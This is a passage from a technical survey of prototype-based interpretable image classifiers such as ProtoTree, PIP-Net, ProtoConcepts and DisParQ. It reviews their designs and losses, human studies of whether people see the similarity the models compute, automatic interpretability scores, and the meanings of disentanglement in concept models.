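To check a ProtoPNet prediction on the birds in full, a user must review 2,000 comparisons. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) reduced this number with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. They compare it to the game "Guess Who?", in which a player narrows down the candidates with yes-or-no questions about appearance.

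Each branching point holds one prototype. The network finds the image patch nearest to the prototype and uses exp(−d), where d is the distance between them, as the probability that the part is present. For the squared distances used above, 0, 0.1 and 1, this gives 1, 0.73 and 0.37. During training, an image goes down both branches, weighted by the probabilities that the part is present or absent. The weight of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the species distributions at the ends of all the paths. After training, the model can follow only the most likely path, which takes about eight comparisons per bird and barely changes the accuracy (82.19% instead of 82.20%).

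ProtoTree needs only the classification loss, without separate loss terms for clustering or separation. A tree for classifying the birds starts with 511 prototypes, and about 200 remain after removing branches that don't predict any species strongly. Nauta and colleagues then replace each remaining prototype with its nearest training patch. This changes the accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points because the prototypes are already very close to real patches.

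In a tree, the absence of a part also counts as evidence. For example, a Scarlet Tanager has a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye. Nauta and colleagues think this is closer to human reasoning, whereas Chen and colleagues had tried to remove such negative evidence through training.

ProtoPool, another successor, lets species share prototypes from a common pool. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) explains that each species has several slots, each of which starts as a probability distribution over the whole pool and gradually settles on one prototype. ProtoPool also subtracts the average similarity across the image from the highest similarity, which favours parts that appear in one place over textures that appear everywhere.

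### Prototypes that look alike

Reducing the number of prototypes can make each one harder to understand. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with clip-art pictures of two children who are happy when there is a sun or a dog. A network that learns only from the labels "happy" and "sad" can place suns and dogs close together and represent both with one prototype. This reduces the loss and satisfies the cluster cost, but a person who sees a sun and a dog in the same prototype will not know what they have in common.

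PIP-Net learns which patches look alike before it learns the classes. It trains on two altered copies of each image, for instance with different colours, that still look similar to a person. For each patch, the network outputs a probability distribution over its concepts. The alignment loss is −log of the dot product of the two copies' distributions, averaged over all patches. This favours assignments that are both consistent between the copies and decisive. If both copies assign a patch entirely to the same concept, the dot product is 1 and the loss is 0. If both split it evenly between the same two concepts, the dot product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

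A network could satisfy it trivially by assigning every patch to the same concept. A second term prevents this by requiring each concept to appear at least once in every batch of images:

−average over concepts of log(tanh(total presence in the batch) + ε)

The tanh function levels off near 1, so the loss is nearly the same for a concept that appears often, such as sky, as for one that appears a few times.

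The classifier then scores each species by adding up the weighted activations of the concepts. A concept's activation is its highest probability in any patch, and the weights cannot be negative, so finding a part can raise a species' score but never lower it. When none of the relevant parts is present, every score stays near zero and the model can decline to classify the image.

Nauta and colleagues call the concepts in PIP-Net prototypes, but the network does not store a point for each one. Schlinge and colleagues class these prototypes as indirect, in contrast to the explicit prototypes of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. Users see the patches with the highest activations for each concept. As in the self-explaining network, these examples illustrate the concepts but do not define them. PIP-Net differs in having a loss that encourages the patches for a concept to look alike.

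The PIP-Net paper compares the designs on CUB as follows:

| Design | Correct species | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes used for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | about 8 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | 202 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 495 | about 10 |

Nauta and colleagues also measured purity, the share of a concept's ten most similar patches that contain the same annotated part of the bird. PIP-Net reached 93% on test images, compared with 46% for ProtoPNet and 14% for ProtoTree. Much of this advantage comes from a newer image network. With the older network that the comparison models used, PIP-Net's purity was 65%, still the highest. Purity is calculated automatically, and it is lower for concepts that a person might grasp at once, such as "anything bright blue".

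### Several examples for one prototype

Even a real patch from a real photograph can be as ambiguous as the yellow square in Bontempelli and colleagues' toy example. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, propose to show several patches whose common feature reveals the concept. In their design, ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball with a centre c and a radius r, and the similarity formula has a ceiling:

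similarity = the smaller of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) and log((r + 1) / (r + ε))

where d is now the distance from the patch to the centre. If r is 0.1, every patch with a d² of 0.1 or less gets the same similarity of 2.4, including a perfect match, which would score 9.2 in ProtoPNet. All training patches inside the ball are therefore equally good examples as far as the model is concerned, and any of them can stand for the concept.

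Ma and colleagues change the losses to keep the balls small and fill them with training patches. Their cluster cost draws each image towards the k nearest prototypes of its species, instead of only the nearest, and another term penalises each ball's squared radius. The model skips projection and ignores balls that contain no training patch. In the version based on ProtoPNet, k is 10 and each species has ten prototypes, so the loss draws every image towards all the prototypes of its species. This helps to give each ball several examples, but it assumes that every photograph shows something close to each of those prototypes.

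### Prototypes on pretrained networks

The designs described above all adjust the image network while learning the prototypes. More recent designs leave a large pretrained network unchanged and learn only the concepts on top of it, which takes less computation and preserves the distances between the network's internal representations.

Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, learn a codebook, a fixed list of prototypes, by assigning each patch to the most similar entry and moving that entry closer to the patch. They then train a classifier with class labels and non-negative weights. In a test with slightly altered images, ProtoPNet lost 8.2 percentage points of accuracy and ProtoQuant lost 1.7 or 0.35, depending on the image network. The underlying networks differ, so the codebook may not be the only reason for ProtoQuant's smaller loss.

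Janusz and colleagues describe their prototypes as grounded in the training data, like those of ProtoPNet and unlike those of PIP-Net. Their prototypes are grounded only in a weaker sense, though. The loss minimises squared distances, which moves each prototype towards the average of its patches, and training has no projection step that would make the prototype equal to one of them.

DisParQ, which Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, introduced in October 2026, does without class labels as well. It builds on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that learned from unlabelled pictures, and describes each image in four steps:

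1. It compares every position in a 32 × 32 grid with 1,024 prototypes, using a softmax over the negative squared distances.
2. It selects the 16 prototypes with the highest average activation across the image, and assigns each position to exactly one of them.
3. For each selected concept, it computes how the region in this image differs from the prototype, and converts the difference into a code called an attribute. Two images may share the concept "wheel" but have different attributes for the type of wheel.
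4. A decoder tries to reproduce DINOv2's own summary of the image from the concepts, their positions and their attributes.

The main loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the decoder's output and the original summary. Other terms encourage coherent regions and distinct concepts. A simple classifier that uses the decoder's output correctly identifies the object in 83.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 83.4% for one that uses DINOv2 directly.

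This accuracy depends partly on the attributes, and it fell by 12.2 percentage points when Pardyl and colleagues removed them. An attribute combines 16 codes with 64 options each, so it can hold far more detail than the choice of one concept among 1,024. A user who recognises "wheel" therefore understands only part of the information the model encodes about that region. The decoder is also a small neural network, so users cannot calculate a concept's contribution by multiplying an activation by a weight, as they can with ProtoPNet. Pardyl and colleagues instead remove one concept at a time and measure how far the score of the predicted class falls.

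DisParQ, like ProtoQuant, learns its prototypes as reference points without a projection step. The newest designs compute activations from distances, as Li and colleagues did, but they drop the requirement, introduced by ProtoPNet, that each prototype be identical to a training patch.

### The case for examples

One argument for prototypes comes from how experts explain their judgements. Chen and colleagues write that ornithologists and physicians point to parts of an image and compare them with typical cases. Citing a review of medical applications, they give the example of radiologists who compare a suspected tumour with prototypical tumour images. A network that works similarly should give explanations in a form these experts already use.

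Case-based reasoning is a branch of artificial intelligence that solves new problems by recalling similar old ones. Li and colleagues place their network in this tradition, citing Janet Kolodner's 1992 introduction and the Bayesian Case Model that Been Kim, Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah published in 2014. Designers of older systems had to choose which features to compare, or else compare raw pixels, which works poorly for images. A neural network can learn a better measure of similarity, and Li and colleagues attribute their model's accuracy to this flexibility. However, the learned measure may not match the one people use, which could make the model harder to understand.

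Nauta and colleagues cite Irving Biederman's 1987 theory of human perception, recognition-by-components, which holds that people recognise objects by dividing them into parts. The theory supports explanations in terms of parts, but it does not imply that people compare each part with a stored example. The PIP-Net paper also cites 2021 experiments by Judy Borowski and colleagues, which found that natural images explain a network's activations to people better than synthetic ones do. Those experiments used ordinary image networks, whose examples are chosen after training. The results are a reason to show people real pictures, which supports PIP-Net's use of examples as much as ProtoPNet's.

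*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, lists three reasons why researchers regard ProtoPNet as interpretable by design: its final layer is a simple linear model, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two. Projection guarantees that each prototype comes from the data, but not that it is meaningful.

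Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) point out in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* that the approach assumes people can interpret a decision as long as they can understand the prototypes. They note that this can fail even when a prototype is clear, because people may not see the same thing in the matching region of the new image. Chen and colleagues examined the nearest patches themselves and reported that these generally shared a meaning, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses, but they did not test this with participants.

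## Whether people see the similarity that the model computes

A prototype network explains a prediction by showing part of the new image beside part of a training image. For a person to understand the prediction from such a pair, three things must be true:

1. The model computes its prediction from the similarity between the two parts.
2. The picture of the prototype shows the person what the model compares.
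3. The person sees the same likeness that the model computes.

The architecture guarantees only that the prediction depends on the similarity scores.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) require that two patches be similar according to ProtoPNet if, and only if, they look similar to a human. They derive this requirement from a definition of interpretability, under which a description must be simple, use a vocabulary that means something to the user, and match what the model does. The requirement fails if the network gives a high similarity score to patches that look nothing alike, or a low score to patches that look the same.

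### One picture fits several concepts

Bontempelli and colleagues' yellow square shows why a single example can be insufficient even when nothing has gone wrong. The network's response to a new patch depends on which concept it has learned:

| New patch | Response if the concept is "yellow" | Response if it is "square" | Response if it is "yellow square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow square | high | high | high |
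| yellow circle | high | low | low |
| blue square | low | high | low |

If the new image also contains a yellow square, a person will agree that the two patches look alike, whichever concept the network has learned. But the person still cannot predict how the network will respond to a yellow circle. Agreeing that two patches match is therefore weaker evidence that someone understands the concept than correctly predicting how the network will respond to a new image.

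Bontempelli and colleagues suggest explaining why a prototype responds, for instance with a map of the pixels or properties that contribute most to its activation. Making such a map requires analysing the network after training, and Chen and colleagues had wanted prototypes to replace that kind of explanation. Ma and colleagues note that even a user who learns that texture is important for a prototype may still wonder which texture.

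### Highlights in the wrong place

The highlighted region can also be the wrong part of the photograph. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree choose the region to display by enlarging their coarse similarity map to the size of the photograph. This assumes that each cell of the map describes the pixels directly beneath it, but in a deep network a cell can depend on a much larger area.

*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme et al., 2023) compared the usual enlargement method with prototypical relevance propagation, which traces a similarity score back through the network to the pixels. With enlargement, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test images seemed to show background instead of the bird. With tracing, only 0.5% did. The network was using the bird, and the enlarged pictures gave a false impression of bias. An earlier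 paper by the same group, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), reports that a second tracing method, SmoothGrads, also removes most of the apparent bias.

Davoodi and colleagues found the opposite error. When the most active area has an irregular shape, ProtoPNet's rectangle around it can include the bird even though the active pixels are in the background. They replaced the rectangles with outlines around the pixels whose activation was above 70%. These outlines still follow the heatmap, so they will be wrong wherever the heatmap is wrong.

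These errors complicate any test of whether people see the similarity that the model computes. If a person says that two highlighted patches look different, the model may be computing a similarity that people do not see, or the highlights may be in the wrong place.

### When computed and visible similarity come apart

Hoffmann and colleagues tested both directions of their equivalence with ProtoPNets trained on the CUB birds, using three different image networks. In the first experiment, they started from photographs that the network classified correctly and in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as a head matching a head. They then searched for a slight change to the pixels that would maximise

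average similarity in a chosen wrong place − average similarity in the original place

No pixel could change by more than 8/255 of its range, which is too little for a person to notice. The network still predicted the right species, but in one example the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had before to the head.

Such changes do not occur by chance in ordinary photographs, and researchers have long known that they can cause errors in neural networks. The experiment therefore shows that a high score is possible without any visible likeness, but not how often this happens.

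The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and, before training, applied strong JPEG compression to their photographs, which leaves marks that people barely notice. They then compared the network's scores for compressed and original versions of test photographs of these species. In the examples they show, the similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower for the original, although the two versions look almost the same. Accuracy was also lower on the originals. The network had apparently learned to treat the compression marks as evidence for the species, since only half of the species had them in training.

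The explanation did not show this. It placed one part of a bird beside a similar part of another bird, and a person would have assumed that the plumage mattered. The ambiguity is the same as with the yellow square, except that one of the candidate properties is practically invisible. Hoffmann and colleagues expect similar problems when images come from different devices or lighting conditions. They are most concerned about medical images, where people are less likely to notice that an explanation is wrong. They do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they report that training on altered images makes the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

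A later experiment completely separated the similarity a model computes from the similarity people see. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) gave prototypes from photographs of cars to ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet built on a newer type of image network. The resulting model identified bird species with 85% accuracy, even though its explanations pair parts of birds with parts of cars.

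The result shows that a model with high accuracy and prototypes from real photographs can still match parts that don't look alike. It doesn't show that ordinary prototypes are this misleading, because Baniecki and Biecek chose the cars deliberately, while ordinary training takes prototypes from the same species as the bird.

Davoodi and colleagues suggest why this can happen. To be classified correctly, an image only has to be closer to the prototypes of the right class than to those of other classes, even if it is far from all of them. For example, a model can correctly classify an image at a distance of 5 from the right prototype and 9 from every other, even if a person would notice no resemblance at a distance of 5. They saw something like this in TesNet, a variant of ProtoPNet that trains the prototypes within a class to be at right angles to one another. With only seven prototypes, one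 for each of seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals, TesNet was about 88% accurate, but its prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched.

### What lay people made of the explanations

The experiments above show what can go wrong, but finding out what happens with ordinary explanations requires asking people. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The studies tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree alongside two methods that explain a prediction with a heatmap. GradCAM highlights the regions that contributed to an ordinary network's prediction, and BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

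In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class. Kim and colleagues removed the class names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about birds. The results for the birds were:

| Method | Right predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Correct choice out of four, when the model was right |
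|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Across these results and others on everyday objects, Kim and colleagues report that participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing and were only 40% accurate when choosing among four options. Both figures are close to the averages over all the methods, but the methods differed widely. With ProtoPNet, participants accepted right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, the largest gap of the four methods. With ProtoTree, the gap was only 3 points. ProtoPNet's explanations therefore contained some information about whether the model was right, although participants still accepted more than half of its wrong predictions.

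The choice among four options was hardest with ProtoTree. A full tree had overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Kim and colleagues showed participants most of the path and left them only the last two decisions. For each decision, participants judged whether the prototype was present in the image. If the two judgements were independent and equally difficult, their score of 33.8% would mean that they got each one right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They probably had trouble judging whether the prototype was present rather than following the tree, because they scored 86.5% on a practice exercise with a simple decision tree.

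Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. For ProtoPNet, they compared rankings instead and found correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither differs significantly from zero (p = 0.49 and p = 0.12), but these p-values imply that each correlation rests on only about ten data points. The ProtoPNet results therefore cannot rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, and the ProtoTree result is better evidence that people and the model judge similarity differently.

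People were not fully aware of their difficulties. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores. They valued the explanations despite these difficulties, so a preference for explanations is poor evidence that the explanations help. On average, they said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, and 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one.

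The participants were not bird experts, and most knew little about machine learning. An ornithologist might notice resemblances they missed or reject matches they accepted. Kim and colleagues write that an ideal study would involve experts who use the model in their own work.

### Clear prototypes but unclear matches

Davoodi and colleagues object to several features of this design. It covers only two prototype networks and one bird dataset. It relies on fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each point on the scale means. It shows prototypes in the misleading rectangles that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use. It also groups the prototypes by class and hides their activations, although the model uses the activations to combine all the prototypes.

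The objection to ratings applies mainly to the correlations, because inconsistent ratings would weaken any real correlation. It matters less for the task of choosing among four options, which has a correct answer. The objection to rectangles applies to every result for the prototype networks, since people may have been judging the wrong region.

In their own study, Davoodi and colleagues replaced the ratings with choices between two items. They trained six prototype networks on images of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. They also included ACE, a method that groups similar image fragments into concepts but makes no predictions. Participants needed a perfect score on a qualification test, and the researchers used hidden check questions to remove those who answered carelessly.

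The researchers tested three things separately. First, participants saw prototypes with a highlighted region and chose the ones that showed only a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car. Second, they saw prototypes beside the regions they matched and decided which pairs were conceptually similar. In these two tests, they could answer "both" or "none". Third, they saw ten matches for an image, each labelled with a class number and a confidence level, and guessed which class the model had predicted.

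| Method | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar | Model's prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| ACE | 53% | 31% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |

(Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position, and SPARROW adds loss terms intended to make prototypes narrower and more distinct. For ACE, a "match" is simply two fragments from the same concept.)

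ProtoTree shows the difference between the first two tests most clearly. People accepted 90% of its prototypes but only 35% of its matches. No method had more than 43% of its matches accepted. When participants chose the more similar of two pairs, TesNet was the only network that did better than the original ProtoPNet, so most later designs had not made matches look more like their prototypes.

The scores may be low partly because the instructions asked for regions that were visually and conceptually very similar. Davoodi and colleagues did not measure how often people would accept two patches known to show the same part of the same species, so it is hard to know what a good score would be. In the first test, a highlight can score well by covering a recognisable part, but a person can approve of a highlighted yellow wing without knowing whether the model uses its colour or its shape.

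The high scores in the last column are weak evidence that people see the similarity the model computes. Every match came with a class number and a confidence level, and participants read in the instructions that the model takes into account how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. They could therefore often find the answer by adding up the numbers without looking at the pictures. The test shows that people can follow how most of these models add up evidence, which the simple final layer already makes easy.

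ProtoPool did poorly because its prototypes belong to several classes, which makes the tally less clear. Its decisions also depend on many prototypes. When Davoodi and colleagues kept only the ten most active prototypes for each bird, 12% of ProtoPool's predictions stayed the same. With 100 of its 202 prototypes, 39% did. The researchers used only images for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's prediction, so even the 49% applies to ProtoPool's easier cases.

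### Several examples instead of one

Ma and colleagues tested whether showing several patches for each prototype, as ProtoConcepts does, helps people more than showing one, as ProtoPNet does. For each of ten test images, participants saw explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes and had to choose which class the model had predicted. About 50 people saw explanations from ProtoConcepts, and about 50 others saw explanations from ProtoPNet.

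With several patches per prototype, participants were right 62.1% of the time. With one patch, they were right 51.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.003).

This supports the idea that additional examples reduce ambiguity, but the comparison does not isolate their effect because the two networks were trained with different losses and use different prototypes. A cleaner test would show one group a single patch from a ProtoConcepts prototype and another group several patches from the same prototype. Even with the extra patches, people chose wrongly in more than a third of cases, though the two highest-scoring classes are often closely related species that are hard to tell apart.

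*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) replaced training patches with artificial images, which an image generator produces to activate one concept at a time. Participants had to distinguish explanations based on the most strongly activated classes from explanations based on random classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 57% and 59% for two methods that show pieces of real images. The evidence is weak because the questionnaire used only three images from ImageNet and three from CUB, and the paper does not report how many people took part.

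### Predicting a concept's response from its top examples

Where examples only illustrate a concept, people can test them by trying to predict how the concept will respond to new images.

Borowski and colleagues tested this with units of an ordinary image network, in 2021 experiments that the PIP-Net paper cites. They showed participants images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. Participants were right 92% of the time with natural images and 82% with synthetic ones, compared with 50% for guessing. But the new images were also extreme cases, so participants only had to tell very strong responses from very weak ones.

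*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), a follow-up by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, tested people on a harder task. Participants predicted which of two patches of an image would change the unit's response more if it were covered. They were right about 60% of the time without example images and 66% to 67% with them. The examples helped people recognise what a unit responds to, but were much less useful for working out which part of an image causes the response.

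Top examples can also suggest a meaning that is too simple. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in a language model. A neuron's top sentences might share an obvious theme in one collection of texts and a different theme in another. Both sets of sentences did activate the neuron, but neither showed everything it responded to. A bird concept whose top examples all come from one set of photographs could mislead people in the same way.

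Pardyl and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled recent comparison of visual concepts. They tested DisParQ against PIP-Net and CFM. CFM takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with a few active features from a large dictionary. The 120 participants did not know which method had produced a concept. The researchers showed every concept in the same way, using the patches that activated it most, and drew the test images from the same set for all three methods.

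In each matching question, participants saw the top patches for one concept and a new image with four marked regions. They chose the region they thought matched the concept, or "none of the above". The correct answer was the region where the model had located the concept, so the test measures how often people agree with the model. Guessing would be correct at most 25% of the time.

| Source of the concepts | All questions | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
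|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69% | 65% | 73% | 69% |
| PIP-Net | 60% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| CFM | 52% | 50% | 57% | 49% |

PartImageNet contains more varied photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects. DisParQ did significantly better than both other methods overall, but almost the same as PIP-Net on birds.

These results are more encouraging than those for matches in the earlier studies. For all three methods, people agreed with the model far more often than chance. But the task was also easier in that the four regions were in different places, so recognising the body part could be enough to find the right one. Someone who sees five wheels can pick the wheel on a new car without knowing whether the model responds to the shape of the rim, the black tyre or the position near the ground. The matching questions also did not test whether people understand the separate codes that DisParQ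 passes on for how each part looks.

Each participant answered seven matching questions per method, and there were three versions of the survey, so the results cover only 21 concepts from each method, while DisParQ alone has 1,024. The statistical tests compare averages across participants, so other people would probably respond similarly to the same concepts, but the tests are weaker evidence about how people would respond to other concepts.

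Participants also rated how consistently each concept showed the same visual feature. Overall, they rated DisParQ's concepts significantly higher than those of the other two methods. But on PartImageNet they gave all three methods similarly low ratings, even though they matched DisParQ's concepts correctly 69% of the time and PIP-Net's only 53%. As in the studies by Kim and colleagues, people's impressions of an explanation did not always reflect how well they performed with it.

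### Automatic scores and human judgement

Schlinge and colleagues provide software for 22 automatic measures of prototype networks, 13 of them new. An earlier score, consistency, measures whether a prototype responds to the same part of the object in different images. Another, stability, measures whether it still responds to that part after a small disturbance to the image. The PIP-Net paper's purity score counts the top patches that share an annotated part.

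None of the studies with people described above calculated the stability score for the concepts that participants saw. For purity and for one version of consistency, Pardyl and colleagues report both automatic scores and human results for the same three methods. They did not test how well the two agree, but their figures allow a rough comparison:

| Source of the concepts | Purity, birds | Correct matches by people, birds | Consistency, PartImageNet | Correct matches by people, PartImageNet |
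|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 54.5 | 65% | 16.3 | 69% |
| PIP-Net | 37.3 | 64% | 10.2 | 53% |
| CFM | 16.1 | 50% | 12.4 | 49% |

The automatic scores for PIP-Net are for the version not yet trained on class labels. Training on labels raises its purity to 47.0 and lowers its consistency to 6.4, but the ranking of the methods stays the same.

The three methods rank in the same order by purity as by how well people did with their concepts, but the gaps between them differ in size. DisParQ's purity is 17 points higher than PIP-Net's, while people did only about one point better with its concepts. CFM scores higher than PIP-Net on consistency, but people did slightly better with PIP-Net. With only three methods, even a perfect match in order could easily be a coincidence.

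Comparing the older networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, gives another rough check. In the PIP-Net paper, ProtoPNet's purity was far higher than ProtoTree's (46% against 14%). In the study by Davoodi and colleagues, people judged only slightly more of ProtoPNet's matches to be similar (40% against 35%), and they accepted far fewer of its prototypes (66% against 90%). If purity measures anything that people notice, it is probably the likeness between matches rather than the clarity of a single prototype. This reading is tentative because the two studies trained their networks separately and used different image networks and datasets.

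Kim and colleagues directly compared automatic measures with people's responses, but for heatmaps. Three measures of how well GradCAM's heatmaps cover the object had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions and no meaningful relationship with their choices among the four options.

Part-based scores also depend on how finely the annotators divided the object into parts. Pardyl and colleagues found that DisParQ did worst, relative to other methods, on close-ups in which one annotated part, usually a head, filled the picture. DisParQ divided the head into concepts such as snout, eyes and ears. The annotations contain only "head", so the score counted most of these concepts as errors, although a person would recognise a snout at least as easily as a head.

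## What disentanglement means and how it is enforced

Disentanglement concerns how the concepts in a model relate to one another. In the strict sense used so far, each activation tracks a single factor of variation, or way in which inputs differ, such as wing colour. Researchers also use the word for weaker properties that are easier to enforce computationally, and a model can have one of these properties without the others.

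### Why separate concepts are easier to read

Suppose a model always gives "striped chest" and "streaked flanks" the same activation as each other, whichever bird it sees. For a given species, weights of 1 and 1 then produce the same score as weights of 2 and 0, or 5 and −3, and training could settle on any of these pairs. A person who saw the −3 would conclude that streaked flanks count against the species, although the model would make the same predictions if both weights were 1.

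The problem also arises when activations are merely correlated. For two concepts, the variance of a class score across images is

w₁² var(c₁) + w₂² var(c₂) + 2w₁w₂ cov(c₁, c₂)

The last term can't be attributed to either concept alone. If the covariance is zero, the term disappears, and a reader can work out each concept's contribution to the variation from that concept's weight and variance.

Separation also matters in an intervention, which changes one activation and leaves the others as they are. If the activation for "striped chest" also carries information about the throat, correcting that activation deletes the throat information. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument for TesNet, the variant of ProtoPNet with prototypes at right angles. They write in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* that entangled concepts make it hard to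 isolate any one concept's effect on the predicted category.

### Four properties with one name

In many networks, a concept activation is the dot product c = v · z, where z is the internal representation of the input and v is a list of numbers of the same length, the concept vector. For two concepts, the four properties are:

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| orthogonal | v₁ · v₂ = 0 |
| uncorrelated | cov(c₁, c₂) = 0 |
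| independent | p(c₁, c₂) = p(c₁) × p(c₂) |
| one factor each | c₁ responds only to factor 1, and c₂ only to factor 2 |

Orthogonality is a property of the concept vectors alone, so their activations can still be correlated across images. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but if the representations of all images lie on the diagonal line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the two activations are always equal.

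Uncorrelated activations can still depend on each other. Let one activation, z, be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, for a bird that faces left, the camera or right. Let another be z², which is 1 for a bird in profile and 0 otherwise. The averages of z and z × z² are both 0, so the covariance of the two activations is zero, even though z determines z² completely. Correlation measures only how well a straight line describes the relationship, and here the relationship is a curve.

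Independence rules this out, but it does not guarantee that each activation has a simple meaning. In the earlier example, the four handwritten strokes are thick or thin and round or straight. Suppose all four are equally common, and that one concept is active for thick strokes while another is active for strokes that are either thick and round or thin and straight. The second concept is active for half of the thick strokes and half of the thin ones, so knowing whether a stroke is thick does not help predict it. The two concepts are therefore independent, although the second responds to both thickness and shape.

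The condition that each activation correspond to one factor excludes this case. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, take this condition from a 2013 review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. A change in one activation should correspond to a change in one factor, and changes in other factors should leave that activation relatively unaffected. Of the four conditions, this is the closest to what a reader needs and the hardest to enforce, because a program needs information about what the factors are.

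The ordering of these properties holds only under certain conditions. Orthogonal vectors guarantee uncorrelated activations only if the representations vary equally in all directions. If the factors themselves are correlated, activations that track one factor each will be correlated too. For example, perfect detectors of black wings and black tails will often respond to the same birds. Kim and Mnih accept that their definition, which assumes independent factors, is "clearly a simplistic one" and suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

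### Orthogonal concept vectors

TesNet gives each bird species ten concept vectors, each with 64 or 128 numbers depending on the image network. A concept's activation is the highest dot product between its vector and any patch of the image. Wang and colleagues add this loss:

orthonormality loss = sum over classes of ‖BBᵀ − I‖²

The rows of the matrix B are the ten vectors of one class, so BBᵀ contains the dot product of every pair. The identity matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Training keeps every vector at length 1, so the diagonal adds nothing and the loss is the sum of the squared dot products between different vectors. Two vectors at 90° add nothing to the loss. Two vectors at 60° have a dot product of 0.5, which appears twice in the matrix and so adds 2 × 0.5² = 0.5.

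The loss applies only within a class. It could not reach zero across all 2,000 vectors, because a 128-dimensional space has at most 128 directions at right angles to one another. To separate the classes, Wang and colleagues add a term that rewards distance between the subspaces spanned by each class's vectors. As in ProtoPNet, training later replaces each vector with a patch from a training image. That step does not guarantee that the vectors stay at right angles, although Wang and colleagues report in their supplement that TesNet's vectors are close to orthogonal and ProtoPNet's are not. They describe the vectors as "uncorrelated (orthogonal)", which treats two separate properties in the table as the same.

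They tested the loss by measuring accuracy, which rose by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points in five of six networks and fell from 81.6% to 80.3% in the sixth. Adding the term for different classes then raised accuracy by up to 2.4 points. The constraint therefore does little harm to accuracy, but these results don't measure whether the activations became less correlated or whether any concept became purer.

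Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, use orthogonality differently. Their concept orthogonal loss compares the features of pairs of images, taken from the layer just before the concept predictions:

concept orthogonal loss = (1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|

Here d₁ is the cosine similarity between features of images that agree on a concept, and d₂ is the similarity between features of images that disagree on it. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The loss therefore pulls the features of two birds with striped chests towards the same direction, and pushes the features of a bird with a striped chest and one without towards a right angle.

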